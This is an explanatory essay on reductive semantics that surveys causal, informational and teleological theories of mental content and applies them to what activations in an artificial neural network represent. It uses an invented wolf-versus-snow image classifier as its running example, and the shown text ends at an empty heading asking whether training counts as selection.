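# Reductive semantics: explaining meaning and reference in physical terms, and what this implies for interpreting AI systems

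## What a physical account of meaning must explain

Reductive semantics is the attempt to explain meaning and reference in terms that the natural sciences already use. When a person thinks that there is a wolf outside, a pattern of brain activity carries the thought. The pattern consists of cells firing at certain rates, and a complete description of the cells would not mention wolves. Most physical things, such as rocks and puddles, are not about anything. A reductive account has to say which further facts make the brain pattern about something, and about wolves rather than sheep. The same question now comes up for artificial neural networks, because machine-learning researchers routinely describe the networks' internal states as representing edges, objects or more abstract features of a scene.

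John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want), also uses the name "reductive semantics" for a planned part of his research. He lists it among the later subgoals in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). The general programme is older than his and does not depend on it.

### Thoughts about what is absent or does not exist

Philosophers call the aboutness of thoughts and words *intentionality*, a term that has no special connection with intending to do something. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. He held that every mental phenomenon is about something and that no physical phenomenon is. In a 1911 appendix, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he contrasted thinking with ordinary relations, which need two existing things. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, for example, both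 of them must exist. But a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never lived, and a person who rightly denies that ghosts exist is still thinking of ghosts, so only the thinker has to exist. Brentano doubted that thinking of something is a relation at all, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational" instead.

A physical account of meaning must explain how people can think about things that don't exist, such as Anna Karenina. This is difficult because physical relations, such as causing, touching or lying next to, hold only between things that exist. The account must also cover thoughts about dinosaurs, which died out long ago, and numbers, which have no location. Even an ordinary belief about another person is puzzling, because the belief is a state inside one person's head, yet what makes it that belief seems to depend partly on someone else, who may be on another continent. Analytic philosophers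 usually start with the simplest cases, true thoughts about particular things that exist in space and time, and then try to extend the account to harder ones like Anna Karenina.

### Vehicles, contents and reference

The *vehicle* is the physical state that represents something, such as a pattern of neural activity. The *content* is what that state represents, for example that there is a wolf. Ink on paper is also a vehicle, and a German and an English newspaper can express the same content with different marks.

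*Reference* is the relation between a word or state and the thing in the world it stands for. A puzzle Gottlob Frege posed in 1892 shows why we should not simply equate reference with content. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, as seen in the evening and in the morning. Yet someone can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is shining. Meeting someone is different, since anyone who met Lionel Jospin in 2001 met the prime minister of France, even without knowing it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the two beliefs about Venus differ in content or only in how the believer grasps a single content. Many physical accounts leave that dispute alone. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), theories that explain content by biological function generally aim to explain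 only the kind of content that determines the conditions under which a belief is true.

Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, states directed at something that can be true or false. If one person believes that it will snow, another fears it and a third wants it, their attitudes differ but have the same content. In *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, Bogdan (1989) identified a further assumption common among philosophers of mind, that attitudes have the effects they do because of their contents, and called it a dogma. This assumption partly explains the interest in the subject, because if contents make no causal difference, it is harder to see why anyone who wants to predict a person or a machine should care about them.

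*Metasemantics* is the theory of which facts give a word or state its content. Semantics in the ordinary sense includes the claim that the German word "Schnee" refers to snow, and metasemantics tries to explain what makes that claim true. A physical account must explain why a state has any content at all, when a puddle has none, and why the state has that content rather than some other. Philosophers have spent most of their effort on the second question.

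Public words and internal states need different explanations. A red octagon means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, and "%" means percent for the same sort of reason. This kind of meaning derives from minds whose thoughts already have content. Thoughts cannot all get their content from an agreement, since people would have to think about the terms to agree on them. Most reductive accounts therefore begin with thought and leave public language for later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives three further reasons for that order: thinking animals appear to have evolved before systems of communication, human infants show fairly sophisticated cognition before they can speak, and some thinking animals are not social. However, some philosophers who study the mating calls of toads or the alarm cries of vervet monkeys assign content to the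 signals without deriving it from anything in the animals' heads.

### Four tests for an account of content

Perhaps the simplest physical theory of meaning is that a state means whatever causes it. In a slightly more careful version, called the crude causal theory, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if, whenever R occurs, the presence of an F has caused it. This theory fails in some cases, and a better theory has to handle them.

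A physical account of meaning must first allow for *misrepresentation*, in which a state's content does not fit the facts, as when someone takes a dog for a wolf. Some things that we loosely call meaning do not allow for this. Colleen's spots, for example, mean that she has measles only if she does have measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well. Beliefs likewise keep their content when they are false, and many philosophers hold that a state that could never be wrong is not a representation.

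The crude theory treats beliefs like the spots. Suppose Joan has a type of belief that cats normally cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that Joan wrongly believes there is a cat. But on the crude theory, the belief cannot mean "cat", because something other than a cat has caused it. It has to mean something like "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan's belief true. The same applies to any other apparent error, because whatever causes the belief becomes part of its content.

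The second test is whether an account assigns a state one content rather than a disjunction, meaning several alternatives joined by "or". Jerry Fodor gave this demand its best-known form in 1984. The *disjunction problem* is the difficulty of explaining why a state that wolves cause, and that dogs sometimes cause, means "wolf" and not "wolf or dog". Both readings fit the record of what has caused the state, and a longer record does not help, because each new cause adds another alternative to the disjunction.

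Besides dogs in bad light, a dose of LSD, a brain tumour or a microelectrode might cause the same state, and a theory should not count any of these as part of what an ordinary thought about wolves means. Similarly, someone who is asked "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" might think of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use this last case to separate the disjunction problem from the problem of error. The hearer has made no mistake, yet a causal theory must still explain why the thought means "dog" and not "dog or question about Fido". So a theory could explain how false beliefs are possible and still leave part of the disjunction problem unsolved. A theorist might reasonably accept that some very simple states have no single content, but accepting this for every human thought about wolves would give up most of what the theory was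 supposed to explain.

The account must also solve the problem of distance. When someone sees a wolf, light travels from the animal to the eye and forms an image on the retina, which triggers signals along the optic nerve that produce a brain state. The account must explain why that state refers to the wolf and not to the light, the retinal image or, in the case of a camera, the pixels. A theory that avoids error by considering only good viewing conditions still faces this problem, because in good daylight, with nothing in the way, the wolf and its retinal image both lead to the brain state every time.

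Finally, the account must not use meaning to explain meaning, as Paul Grice's 1948 theory does. Grice proposed, roughly, that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This may be a good theory of speech, but intentions and acts of recognition have contents of their own, and Grice did not say where those come from. The circularity is often harder to spot. Suppose a theorist says that a state means whatever causes it when the perceiver is not mistaken. To be mistaken is to misrepresent, so this definition of content already relies on the notion of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories describes this circularity as the recurring problem with attempts to separate the causes that fix content from all the others, and finds no attempt that philosophers generally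 agree has succeeded.

### What "reductive" requires

To say that one thing reduces to another is to say, in J. J. C. Smart's phrase, that it is nothing "over and above" the other. The reduced thing is usually still considered real, as heat is even though it reduces to the motion of molecules. By contrast, chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, but concluded that there was no such substance when the oxygen theory replaced the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* treats cases like phlogiston as elimination and mostly reserves "reduction" for cases like heat. A reductive semanticist in this sense believes that thoughts really have contents.

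Ernest Nagel's influential 1961 model suggests what a successful reduction of meaning would look like. In his model, scientists reduce one theory to another by deriving the laws of the first from the second, using *bridge principles* that connect the two vocabularies, typically in the form "if and only if". A bridge principle for meaning would have the form "vehicle V has content C if and only if condition X holds", where X is specified without words like "means", "refers" or "believes". X need not match what ordinary speakers have in mind when they talk about beliefs, just as people could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemistry. Defenders of functional theories of content often present their project as a similar attempt to find out what content is, whether or not speakers would recognise the answer.

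A physical account must also explain what in the world a belief about hands matches, since physics has no terms for hands, wolves or snow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reductive Reference* (2008), an essay that many people in AI alignment know, argues that reality has only one level, although people think on many, about hands and fingers as well as atoms, because tracking quarks would be impractical. Beliefs about the higher levels can still be true. An engineer's model of an aeroplane includes the wings explicitly, while the quantum physics of the aeroplane contains them only implicitly, and the aeroplane still flies. Physics supports the claim that hands are not fundamental, but not the claim that there are no hands.

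Yudkowsky's *Mixed Reference* (2012) argues that a belief can be true or false only if it has a truth condition, which sorts the possible low-level states of the universe into those that fit the belief and those that do not. For example, the belief that there are apples on the table fits some arrangements of particles and not others, even though there is no particle of appleness.

Nobody can list the arrangements that count as snow, however, so we still need to explain how the word gets attached to them. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky compares the word to a promissory note. An observer sees white stuff on several occasions, supposes that it has a stable hidden cause and calls that cause "snow". The word then stands for whatever falls inside a simple boundary around those hidden causes, wherever that boundary turns out to lie. The observer can be wrong about particular cases. If some of the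 white stuff was plastic, an ideally informed scientist would see that the real snow forms a tight cluster and would draw the boundary to exclude the plastic.

The argument about truth seems right. It requires only that hands are not an extra ingredient of the world, not that reality has a single level, a premise one commenter on the essay disputed. The essay is much less complete as metasemantics. The simple boundary is in effect a proposed solution to the disjunction problem, because it excludes the plastic. But Yudkowsky offers no measure of simplicity. The patterns of white light that reach the observer's eye might form a tight cluster too, which is the problem of distance again. Also, an observer who supposes a cause and names it is already thinking about something. Yudkowsky acknowledges the gap, writing that nobody can supply a function that takes physical descriptions of a brain and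 a snowflake and returns whether the belief that snow is white is true.

### Neural networks and the snow unit

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit holds a number, which the program computes from the numbers in earlier layers. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer takes in the brightness and colour of the pixels and the last layer gives a label, such as "wolf" or "dog". Weights determine how strongly each unit affects units in later layers. The computer, rather than a programmer, sets these weights during training by running labelled examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights until most of the network's labels are correct.

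An *activation* is the numerical state of a network's units while the network processes an input. A new photograph produces new activations, but the weights stay the same. Activations are the obvious candidates for vehicles of content in a network, much as patterns of neural firing are in a brain.

Researchers study activations in two main ways. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a given property from a network's activations. To look for grass, researchers might record the activations for a thousand photographs, mark which photographs show grass, train a probe on this data, and test whether it can identify grass in new photographs from their activations alone. Probing doesn't change how the network runs. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's activations to see how this affects later processing. Researchers might hold one unit at zero while the network processes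 a photograph, let the later layers run, and check whether the network still produces the same label.

Engineers freely call a model's internal states "representations", meaning encodings of data that the model can use. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage, which doesn't require a theory of what fixes content. They object to stronger conclusions drawn from it, such as that a model has captured the structure of reality. Those conclusions are subject to the old tests for a theory of content. An activation may correlate with a distant object, the light that object reflects, background conditions, and the cases the network gets wrong, and correlation alone does not determine which of these the activation represents.

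In an invented example, an image classifier far simpler than any real network sorts 1,000 photographs, 500 of wolves and 500 of dogs. Snow appears in 450 of the wolf photographs and 50 of the dog photographs. One unit in the network, U, is active exactly when a photograph contains snow, and the classifier gives the label "wolf" exactly when U is active.

| | Snow: U active, label "wolf" | No snow: U inactive, label "dog" |
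|---|---|---|
| Wolf photographs | 450 (label right) | 50 (label wrong) |
| Dog photographs | 50 (label wrong) | 450 (label right) |

The classifier is right about 900 photographs out of 1,000, or 90%. Does U mean "snow" or "wolf"?

The case for "snow" is that U is active exactly when snow is present. On that reading U makes no errors, and the mistake comes in the later step that turns snow into the label "wolf". The case for "wolf" is that the network's job is to tell wolves from dogs, and U determines its answer. On that reading U is wrong 100 times, because it is active for 50 dogs and inactive for 50 wolves. U could also mean "wolf in snow or dog in snow", which again leaves it with no errors, or some pattern of pixels that snow produces in a photograph. The table would be the same whichever reading was correct. Theories of content disagree about whether choosing between them requires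 knowing what causes U to become active, how training shaped it, what the rest of the network does with it, or something about the people who use the labels.

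## Causal and informational theories of content

Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor tried to keep the central idea of the crude causal theory while allowing for error. They start from reliable indication, as when smoke indicates fire or a fuel gauge indicates how much petrol is in the tank. Perhaps a pattern of brain activity means "wolf" because it indicates wolves in much the same way.

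### Stampe and normal conditions

Stampe's "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation" (1977) opposed the older view that a picture or thought represents whatever it resembles. Suppose Judy and Trudy are identical twins. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, and a bad one may not look much like either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, the photograph is of Judy because she played the right causal part in producing it.

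Stampe allowed for error by appealing to what he called fidelity conditions. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean that the tree lived for twelve years. In a drought year it may add none, and the stump then misrepresents the tree's age, because the rings still mean what they would have meant in normal weather.

In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, named for the university where Stampe and Dretske both worked, Fodor (1984) objected that nothing about the tree determines which conditions are normal. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body temperature. We could treat a steady body temperature as the normal condition and say that the coin represents the air temperature, or we could do the reverse. The choice is easy for a thermometer only because people made it to measure something. Even if we knew which conditions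 were normal, we would know only what the rings mean under those conditions. If wood-boring insects leave extra rings, we still need a reason to say that those rings misrepresent the tree's age instead of correctly representing the insects' damage.

### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) started from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a signal carries about its source. Dretske wanted to know which information it carries. His own summary, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), defines this as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

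P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. So a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability that there is some petrol is 1. The other clause excludes anything the receiver could have worked out without the signal.

Dretske defended the strict requirement of a probability of 1 against lower thresholds such as 0.9. Suppose a signal makes it 0.91 probable that an animal is a wolf and 0.91 probable that it is male. If the two are independent, the probability that it is a male wolf is only about 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.9 the signal would carry each piece of information but not both together. Chains of signals have a similar problem. If C indicates B with probability 0.91, and B indicates A with probability 0.91, then C may indicate A with a probability of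 only 0.83, so the information would be lost even though each link met the threshold. Dretske also thought that information should be enough for knowledge. A threshold of 0.9 would not ensure this, because someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

The obvious worry is that hardly anything has a probability of 1. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, called the requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Dretske answered that we always measure information against a background that we hold fixed, which he called the channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but we assume it is sound when we ask what the reading indicates. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air. He conceded that what we hold fixed is partly a pragmatic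 matter. This seems to me a larger concession than it looks for a reductive theory, because the channel conditions partly determine what a state indicates, and pragmatic choices require someone with interests to make them.

### The learning period

If the probability that s is F is 1, then s is F (setting aside cases of measure zero). So a signal can't carry false information. Dretske accepted this and said that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so a belief's content can't simply be the information it carries.

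A signal also carries far more information than any one belief contains. Anything that indicates a square also indicates a rectangle. Dretske compared a photograph of a cup with the sentence "The cup has coffee in it". The photograph cannot convey that there is coffee without also conveying roughly how much there is and what the cup looks like. He called the photograph's coding analog and the sentence's digital, because the sentence conveys nothing more specific about the cup. On his view, acquiring a concept means learning to extract one piece of information from rich sensory states and discard the rest.

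He then used learning to explain error. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers, until some structure in the child's brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. The structure now has the role of carrying that information. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure keeps the content it acquired in training, and the child has a false belief. (In later work Dretske developed this idea of a role into a theory based on function.)

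Fodor called the proposal "ingenious but hopeless". He objected that no definite moment separates learning a concept from using it, and that the proposal doesn't explain how an innate state could be false. His main objection applies even if training does have a sharp end. If an aeroplane had flown past during the lessons, it would presumably have triggered the structure, since an aeroplane triggers it now. The child therefore acquired a structure that responds to birds or aeroplanes, so the supposedly false belief is true.

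If Dretske replies that the teacher would have corrected the child, then the content depends on what the teacher intends to reward, and intentions already have contents. I think Fodor is right about this version of the theory. The circularity objection is weaker when the correction comes from a process without intentions, such as natural selection, but a theory that relies on one no longer explains content by indication alone.

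### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor offered his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in "A Theory of Content" (1990). He noticed that mistakes seem to depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can state his conditions for a brain state C. It means "cow" if:

1. It is a law that cows cause C.
2. Anything else that actually causes C does so only because cows cause C, while cows do not cause C only because the other thing does.
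3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from cows to C would break the other links at that same moment.

"Law" here means a generalisation that holds other things being equal, like those in geology or biology. The condition about time excludes cases where the dependence is historical. Pavlov's dog, for example, salivates at a bell because food made it salivate earlier, but its salivation does not mean "food".

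Suppose someone sees a horse at dusk, takes it for a cow, and goes into state C. Cows normally cause C, so there is a law of the required kind. Fodor would argue that if cows stopped causing C, the horse would too, because it caused C only by being mistaken for a cow. But if better lighting stopped horses at dusk from causing C, cows would still cause it. The dependence runs only one way, so C means "cow" and the person is wrong about the horse. Nor does C mean "cow or horse at dusk", because the link between that disjunction and C depends on the link from cows.

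This gets the right answer, but the result depends on how we imagine breaking the link between cows and C. Suppose that cows and horses at dusk both produce a certain four-legged outline on the retina, and that this outline triggers C. If we rewire the brain so that the outline no longer triggers C, both animals stop causing C. If we instead imagine that cows had a different shape, cows would stop causing C, but horses at dusk would still cause it. In that case, the link from horses to C never depended on the link from cows to C. Both links depended on the outline, so C should mean the outline.

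Fodor replied that no single outline matters. We recognise cows from many angles, and by sound and smell, so the link from cows to C would survive the loss of any one of these routes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the link from a moo to C and the link from an outline to C do not depend on each other, so there may be no basic law on which all the others depend.

The same choice makes the theory look circular. C is a neurochemical event, so we would expect many things to be able to produce it independently of cows. We would naturally explain why the horse's ability to cause C depends on cows by saying that C means "cow" and the person mistook the horse for one. But this explanation uses meaning to explain the dependence that was supposed to explain meaning. Fodor replies that his conditions mention only causes, laws and dependence, and that it doesn't matter what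 maintains the dependence, even if it is the thinker's beliefs. This reply keeps the definition from being explicitly circular, but it doesn't tell us which counterfactual situations to consider.

Hilary Putnam pressed this point in *A Theory of Reference*, one of his Gifford Lectures. If someone asked him what would happen if cats didn't cause uses of the word "cat", he would ask what situation they had in mind. If they meant one in which the word referred to something else, they would be relying on the notion of reference, which Fodor set out to define. Putnam also argued that the dependence sometimes runs both ways. Impostors cause people to say "soldier". If they stopped doing so, it would most likely be because the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would stop causing people to say it too. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who can infallibly spot an impostor, but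 Putnam thought that such a world was much further from ours than one in which the word had changed its meaning.

Some other cases are hard for the theory even if we agree on how to evaluate the counterfactuals:

- **Electrodes and drugs.** A well-placed electrode could produce C whether or not cows do. The word "actually" in Fodor's conditions helps, because few people have electrodes in their brains, but it does not help with someone who really takes a hallucinogen.
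- **Indistinguishable kinds.** Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once could not tell apart. If either stopped causing the thought "jade", so would the other. The dependence is symmetric, so the thought can mean neither mineral, and a similar argument prevents it from meaning jade in general.
- **Parts and stages.** Whenever a cow causes C, so do undetached parts of the cow and a brief temporal stage of it. Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, used such cases to argue that no naturalistic account on offer gives contents as determinate as the ones we ascribe.

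### What the snow unit indicates

The snow-unit case shows what these theories can explain about a simple network. Half of the 1,000 photographs show wolves and half contain snow, so learning whether a photograph shows a wolf, or whether it contains snow, gives 1 bit of information, as much as learning the result of a fair coin toss. U tracks snow perfectly, so it carries the full 1 bit about snow.

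U leaves some uncertainty about wolves. When it is active, the photograph shows a wolf with probability 450/500 = 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, and when it is inactive these figures are reversed. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so U carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about wolves. That is over half of what a perfect wolf detector would carry. For Dretske, though, these are averages, which measure how much information a signal carries and not what it is. The probability of snow given that U is active is 1, and the probability of a wolf is 0.9. So when U is active it carries the information that there is snow, and does not carry the information that there is a wolf.

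On the learning account, content depends on which properties the learner has become sensitive to, so neither the training label "wolf" nor the trainers' intentions settle what U represents. Dretske considered a child who is learning the concept of water from samples that all contain oxygen atoms. The child does not acquire the concept of oxygen this way, as a test with rust or air could show. Similarly, U responds to an empty snowfield and not to a wolf on grass, so it has become sensitive to snow.

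The snowfield also rules out "wolf in snow or dog in snow". That disjunction has a probability of 1 given U in these 1,000 photographs, but only because none of them shows an empty field. Dretske required a lawful connection, so a coincidence in the sample is not enough. On his view, a state can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, even if every sphere around happens to be plastic.

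Fodor's conditions lead to the same answer. Photographs of wolves activate U only because many of them contain snow. If snow stopped activating U, wolf photographs would stop activating it too. If photographers photographed wolves only in summer, wolf photographs would no longer activate U, but snow still would.

Both theories therefore give a good reason to interpret U as "snow" rather than "wolf". They give much less reason to reject the pattern of pixels that snow produces as U's content, because the probability of some such pattern given U is also 1, and snow activates U only through the pixels. Dretske's answer is also fragile. If a single photograph of white sand also activated U, the probability of snow given U would fall to 500/501. U would then no longer carry the information that there is snow, unless we made the absence of white sand a channel condition.

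### From perception to democracy

The case for these theories is strongest in perception. The things we see regularly affect our sense organs, and we can study how they do so without first deciding what anyone means. In Dretske's examples, the discharge of a photoreceptor indicates that a photon has arrived, and a pattern of discharge in a group of ganglion cells indicates a sharp edge in the light. Dretske also wanted to allow that frogs, rats and dogs can know things about their surroundings, although they may be unable to reason about evidence. A causal theory can allow this because it does not require an animal to have a language or to justify what it perceives. It can also explain why we make more mistakes at dusk, when the light from a horse is harder to tell apart from the light from a cow.

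Causal theories have much more trouble explaining thoughts about things we can't perceive. The addition function, for example, is an abstract object and causes nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so thoughts about addition can get their content in another way, perhaps from their role in inference. To explain thoughts about unicorns, a theory like Fodor's can appeal to a law connecting the property of being a unicorn with those thoughts, even though no unicorns exist. This doesn't work for thoughts about Vulcan, a nonexistent planet, because laws connect properties, not individuals.

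Even things that exist may never cause the thoughts that refer to them. Putnam imagined the word "superbillionaire", for someone with at least a hundred billion dollars. If the few superbillionaires hid their wealth and avoided the word, they might never cause anyone to use it, yet it would still refer to them.

Real democracies, unlike abstract objects such as addition, can cause people to think about democracy. But they mostly do so through lessons, newspapers and conversation, and a dictatorship that holds sham elections can cause the same thoughts in the same ways. To say that the sham cases depend on the real ones, we would have to appeal to what people believe about voting and power. Fodor allows beliefs to sustain a causal link without being part of the content. This is plausible for cows, which a person can recognise while knowing very little about them, but much less so for democracy,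 because there would hardly be a causal link without the beliefs. The causal theory would still have to explain what those beliefs mean.

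## Theories that ground content in function and history

Natural selection eliminates mistakes through a process that does not depend on thoughts, unlike the teaching in Fodor's objection to Dretske. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that build on this. They explain what a state represents by its function, and its function by the history that made the state persist.

### Proper functions

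A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped blood survived and had offspring with similar hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's *proper function*, a term Ruth Millikan introduced in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). The proper function of a trait or state is the effect for which evolution, learning or training selected it.

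A trait keeps its proper function even when it fails to perform it. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. This is why we can call a stopped heart defective, but not a rock that has stopped rolling. A trait can also have a function that it rarely performs. Almost every sperm cell fails to fertilise an egg, but enough succeeded in the past to explain why sperm exist.

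On a historical theory, misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction. Suppose selection favoured a state in rabbits' brains because it occurred when foxes were near and made the rabbits run. If wind in a bush produces the state today, the state fails to do what selection favoured it for, and the rabbit wrongly represents a fox. The crude causal theory would include both wind and foxes in the state's content, but a historical theory excludes wind because a new cause does not change what happened to the rabbit's ancestors. Selection can even favour a state that is wrong most of the time, since running from a bush wastes a little energy, while ignoring a fox can be fatal.

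### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers who accept this much still disagree about which contents functions determine, and their usual example is the frog. In "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres that respond to small dark objects moving across the frog's view. In a pond such objects are usually insects, and the frog snaps at them. It also snaps at small moving pellets, and it can starve among motionless dead flies. If the frog's state means "food", the frog is wrong about the pellet, but if the state means "small dark moving thing", the frog saw the pellet correctly, even though snapping at it brought no food.

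Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot determine whether frogs represent insects or small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were insects, so frogs that snapped at one also snapped at the other, and they had the same number of offspring whichever way we describe their target. The disjunction problem would then return as indeterminacy, where all the relevant facts fit several incompatible contents.

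"Biosemantics" (Millikan 1989) explains the content of the frog's state by looking at the parts of the frog that use it. The visual system produces the state, and the mechanisms that aim the tongue and swallow the catch use it. For Millikan, the content is the condition that had to hold for those mechanisms to do their job in the way that explains why selection kept them. Snapping at dark, moving things helped frogs survive only when those things were food, so the state means something like "frog food here", and it is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. This also deals with the problem of distance, since the food nourished the frog and the image on the retina did not.

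A drawback of Millikan's theory is that a state can represent things the animal cannot recognise. Paul Pietroski (1992) imagined animals called kimus, which climb a hill every dawn because they like the red glow in the sky. The climb takes them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley. This escape explains why natural selection preserved the brain state that the glow produces. On this theory, then, the state should mean something like "no snorfs this way", even if no kimu could recognise a snorf standing in front of it. Millikan's defenders can accept this result, but it is strange to attribute that content to an animal that seems only to be looking at the sky.

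David Papineau, in *Reality and Representation* (1987), started from desires instead. On his account, a desire is for whatever result it has the function of bringing about, and a belief's truth condition is the circumstance in which the actions it leads to would satisfy the desires behind them. For example, if a belief leads a hungry person to open a cupboard, and this satisfies the hunger only when the cupboard contains bread, then the belief is that the cupboard contains bread. A frog has no separate beliefs and desires, because a single state both detects the target and triggers the snap. Papineau later concluded that the frog's state lacks fully determinate content, whereas human beliefs, which combine with many different desires, have it. It is reasonable to accept indeterminacy in the frog's case, since little depends on whether a frog thinks of food or of dots.

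Karen Neander, in a 1995 paper and in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), held that a perceptual state represents whatever the mechanism producing it has the function of responding to. To respond to something is to be affected by it, and a fly's size, darkness and motion affect a frog's eye, but its nutritional value does not. On this view the state means "small dark moving thing", so a frog that snaps at a small dark moving pellet has represented it correctly. The frog would be wrong if a damaged nerve produced the state when nothing was there.

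Neander argued that this is how neuroscientists already explain such behaviour. When Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of cardboard in front of toads, the toads hunted a strip that moved along its length, as a worm does, and mostly ignored the same strip when it moved upright. To explain how the toad's brain produces this difference, a scientist needs to know that its cells respond to a combination of shape and motion; knowing that worms are nutritious does not help. On the problem of distance, Neander argued that the object is the content because the mechanism responds to the pattern on the retina as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

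Neander's analysis also weakens Fodor's argument. Frogs got food by responding to small dark moving things, but the two properties had different effects, since being small, dark and moving set off the snap and being food nourished the frog. Millikan and Neander can both accept all of this history. They disagree about which property the frog's perceptual state represents, and more facts about frogs would not settle that.

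Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) applied the idea of function to individual learning. Suppose a young bird eats an orange butterfly that tastes foul. Some state in its brain already indicated orange wings, and learning now connects that state to avoidance because of what it indicated. Dretske called this recruitment. It gives the state the function of indicating orange wings, and because the state can fail to perform that function, it can misrepresent. Its content also explains why it now causes the bird to turn away. Dretske thought inherited wiring such as the frog's could not give content this explanatory role, because the frog would be wired the same way whatever its own states had indicated during its life.

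### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines function with the correlations that interested Dretske. Shea wanted to explain the states that cognitive scientists find in brains rather than ordinary beliefs. The account works in three steps:

1. **Find the task.** A system has a *task function* if it reliably brings about some outcome from different starting points and in varied conditions, and if some process has stabilised its doing so. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's own survival.
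2. **Find the relations the system could exploit.** An internal state may correlate with a condition in the world, which means that the condition is more probable when the state occurs. Or a group of states may have a structural correspondence with the world, as when relations among cells in a rat's hippocampus mirror the distances between places in a maze.
3. **Find the relation that explains success.** The content is the condition whose correlation or correspondence with the internal states explains how the system achieves the task, without the explanation having to pass through some further relation.

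In the frog's case, the task is getting food. The state correlates with small dark moving things, but this helps the frog only because such things tend to be food. The state's correlation with food explains the frog's success directly, so Shea's test suggests that the state represents food, as Millikan's does.

Shea does not need Dretske's requirement that the probability be 1. A correlation of 0.9 can explain why a system usually succeeds, and the exceptions explain why it sometimes fails. But on Shea's theory, content depends on a task. Landau and Keren apply this point to machine learning, where researchers often compare the activations of different networks without reference to any task. They doubt that this is a coherent way to assess what activations represent, and suggest studying what the activations contribute to particular functions.

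### Swampman and the chance network

If content depends on history, the mental states of a creature without the right history have no content. Donald Davidson imagined such a creature in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by accident produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson, called Swampman, which walks home and appears to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson thought Swampman could not recognise them, because it had never met them. Critics of teleosemantics use the case as an objection. If someone throws a stone, Swampman ducks just as Davidson would, because of the same brain events. It seems arbitrary to explain Davidson's ducking by a belief about a stone while denying that Swampman has one.

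Millikan accepted that Swampman has no beliefs. In her view, a theory of content tries to discover what beliefs are, much as chemists discovered what water is, rather than analyze how people would describe imaginary cases. She also thought history matters because common ancestry explains why what biologists learn from a few hearts applies to other hearts. Swampman has no such connection to humans, so the only reason to classify him with them is a coincidental resemblance.

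According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that the new creature has no settled content at first, because representation explains why a system succeeds or fails, and in the first instant nothing yet counts as success. But he holds that the creature can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. Swampman would then lack beliefs for a short time rather than for his whole life. It is still odd that the first duck and the hundredth should need different explanations, but this is easier to accept than Millikan's conclusion, and Shea's reply keeps the account of error.

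The case is easier to state for machines. Two copies of the snow classifier could have identical weights, one set produced by training and the other by a random number generator. Even if the network had only 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, so nobody will ever come across one. But the two networks would have the same activations and give the same labels for every photograph. Historical theories imply that only the trained network's states have content.

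Copying trained weights to another computer does not raise this difficulty. The copies are there because of what the original weights did in training, just as a child's heart is there because of what its ancestors' hearts did. The chance network could also acquire functions, much as Shea describes, if people noticed that it worked and kept it for that reason. But when it first runs, no measurement of its activations could reveal that it lacks content, because that depends on where its weights came from.

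### Does training count as selection?

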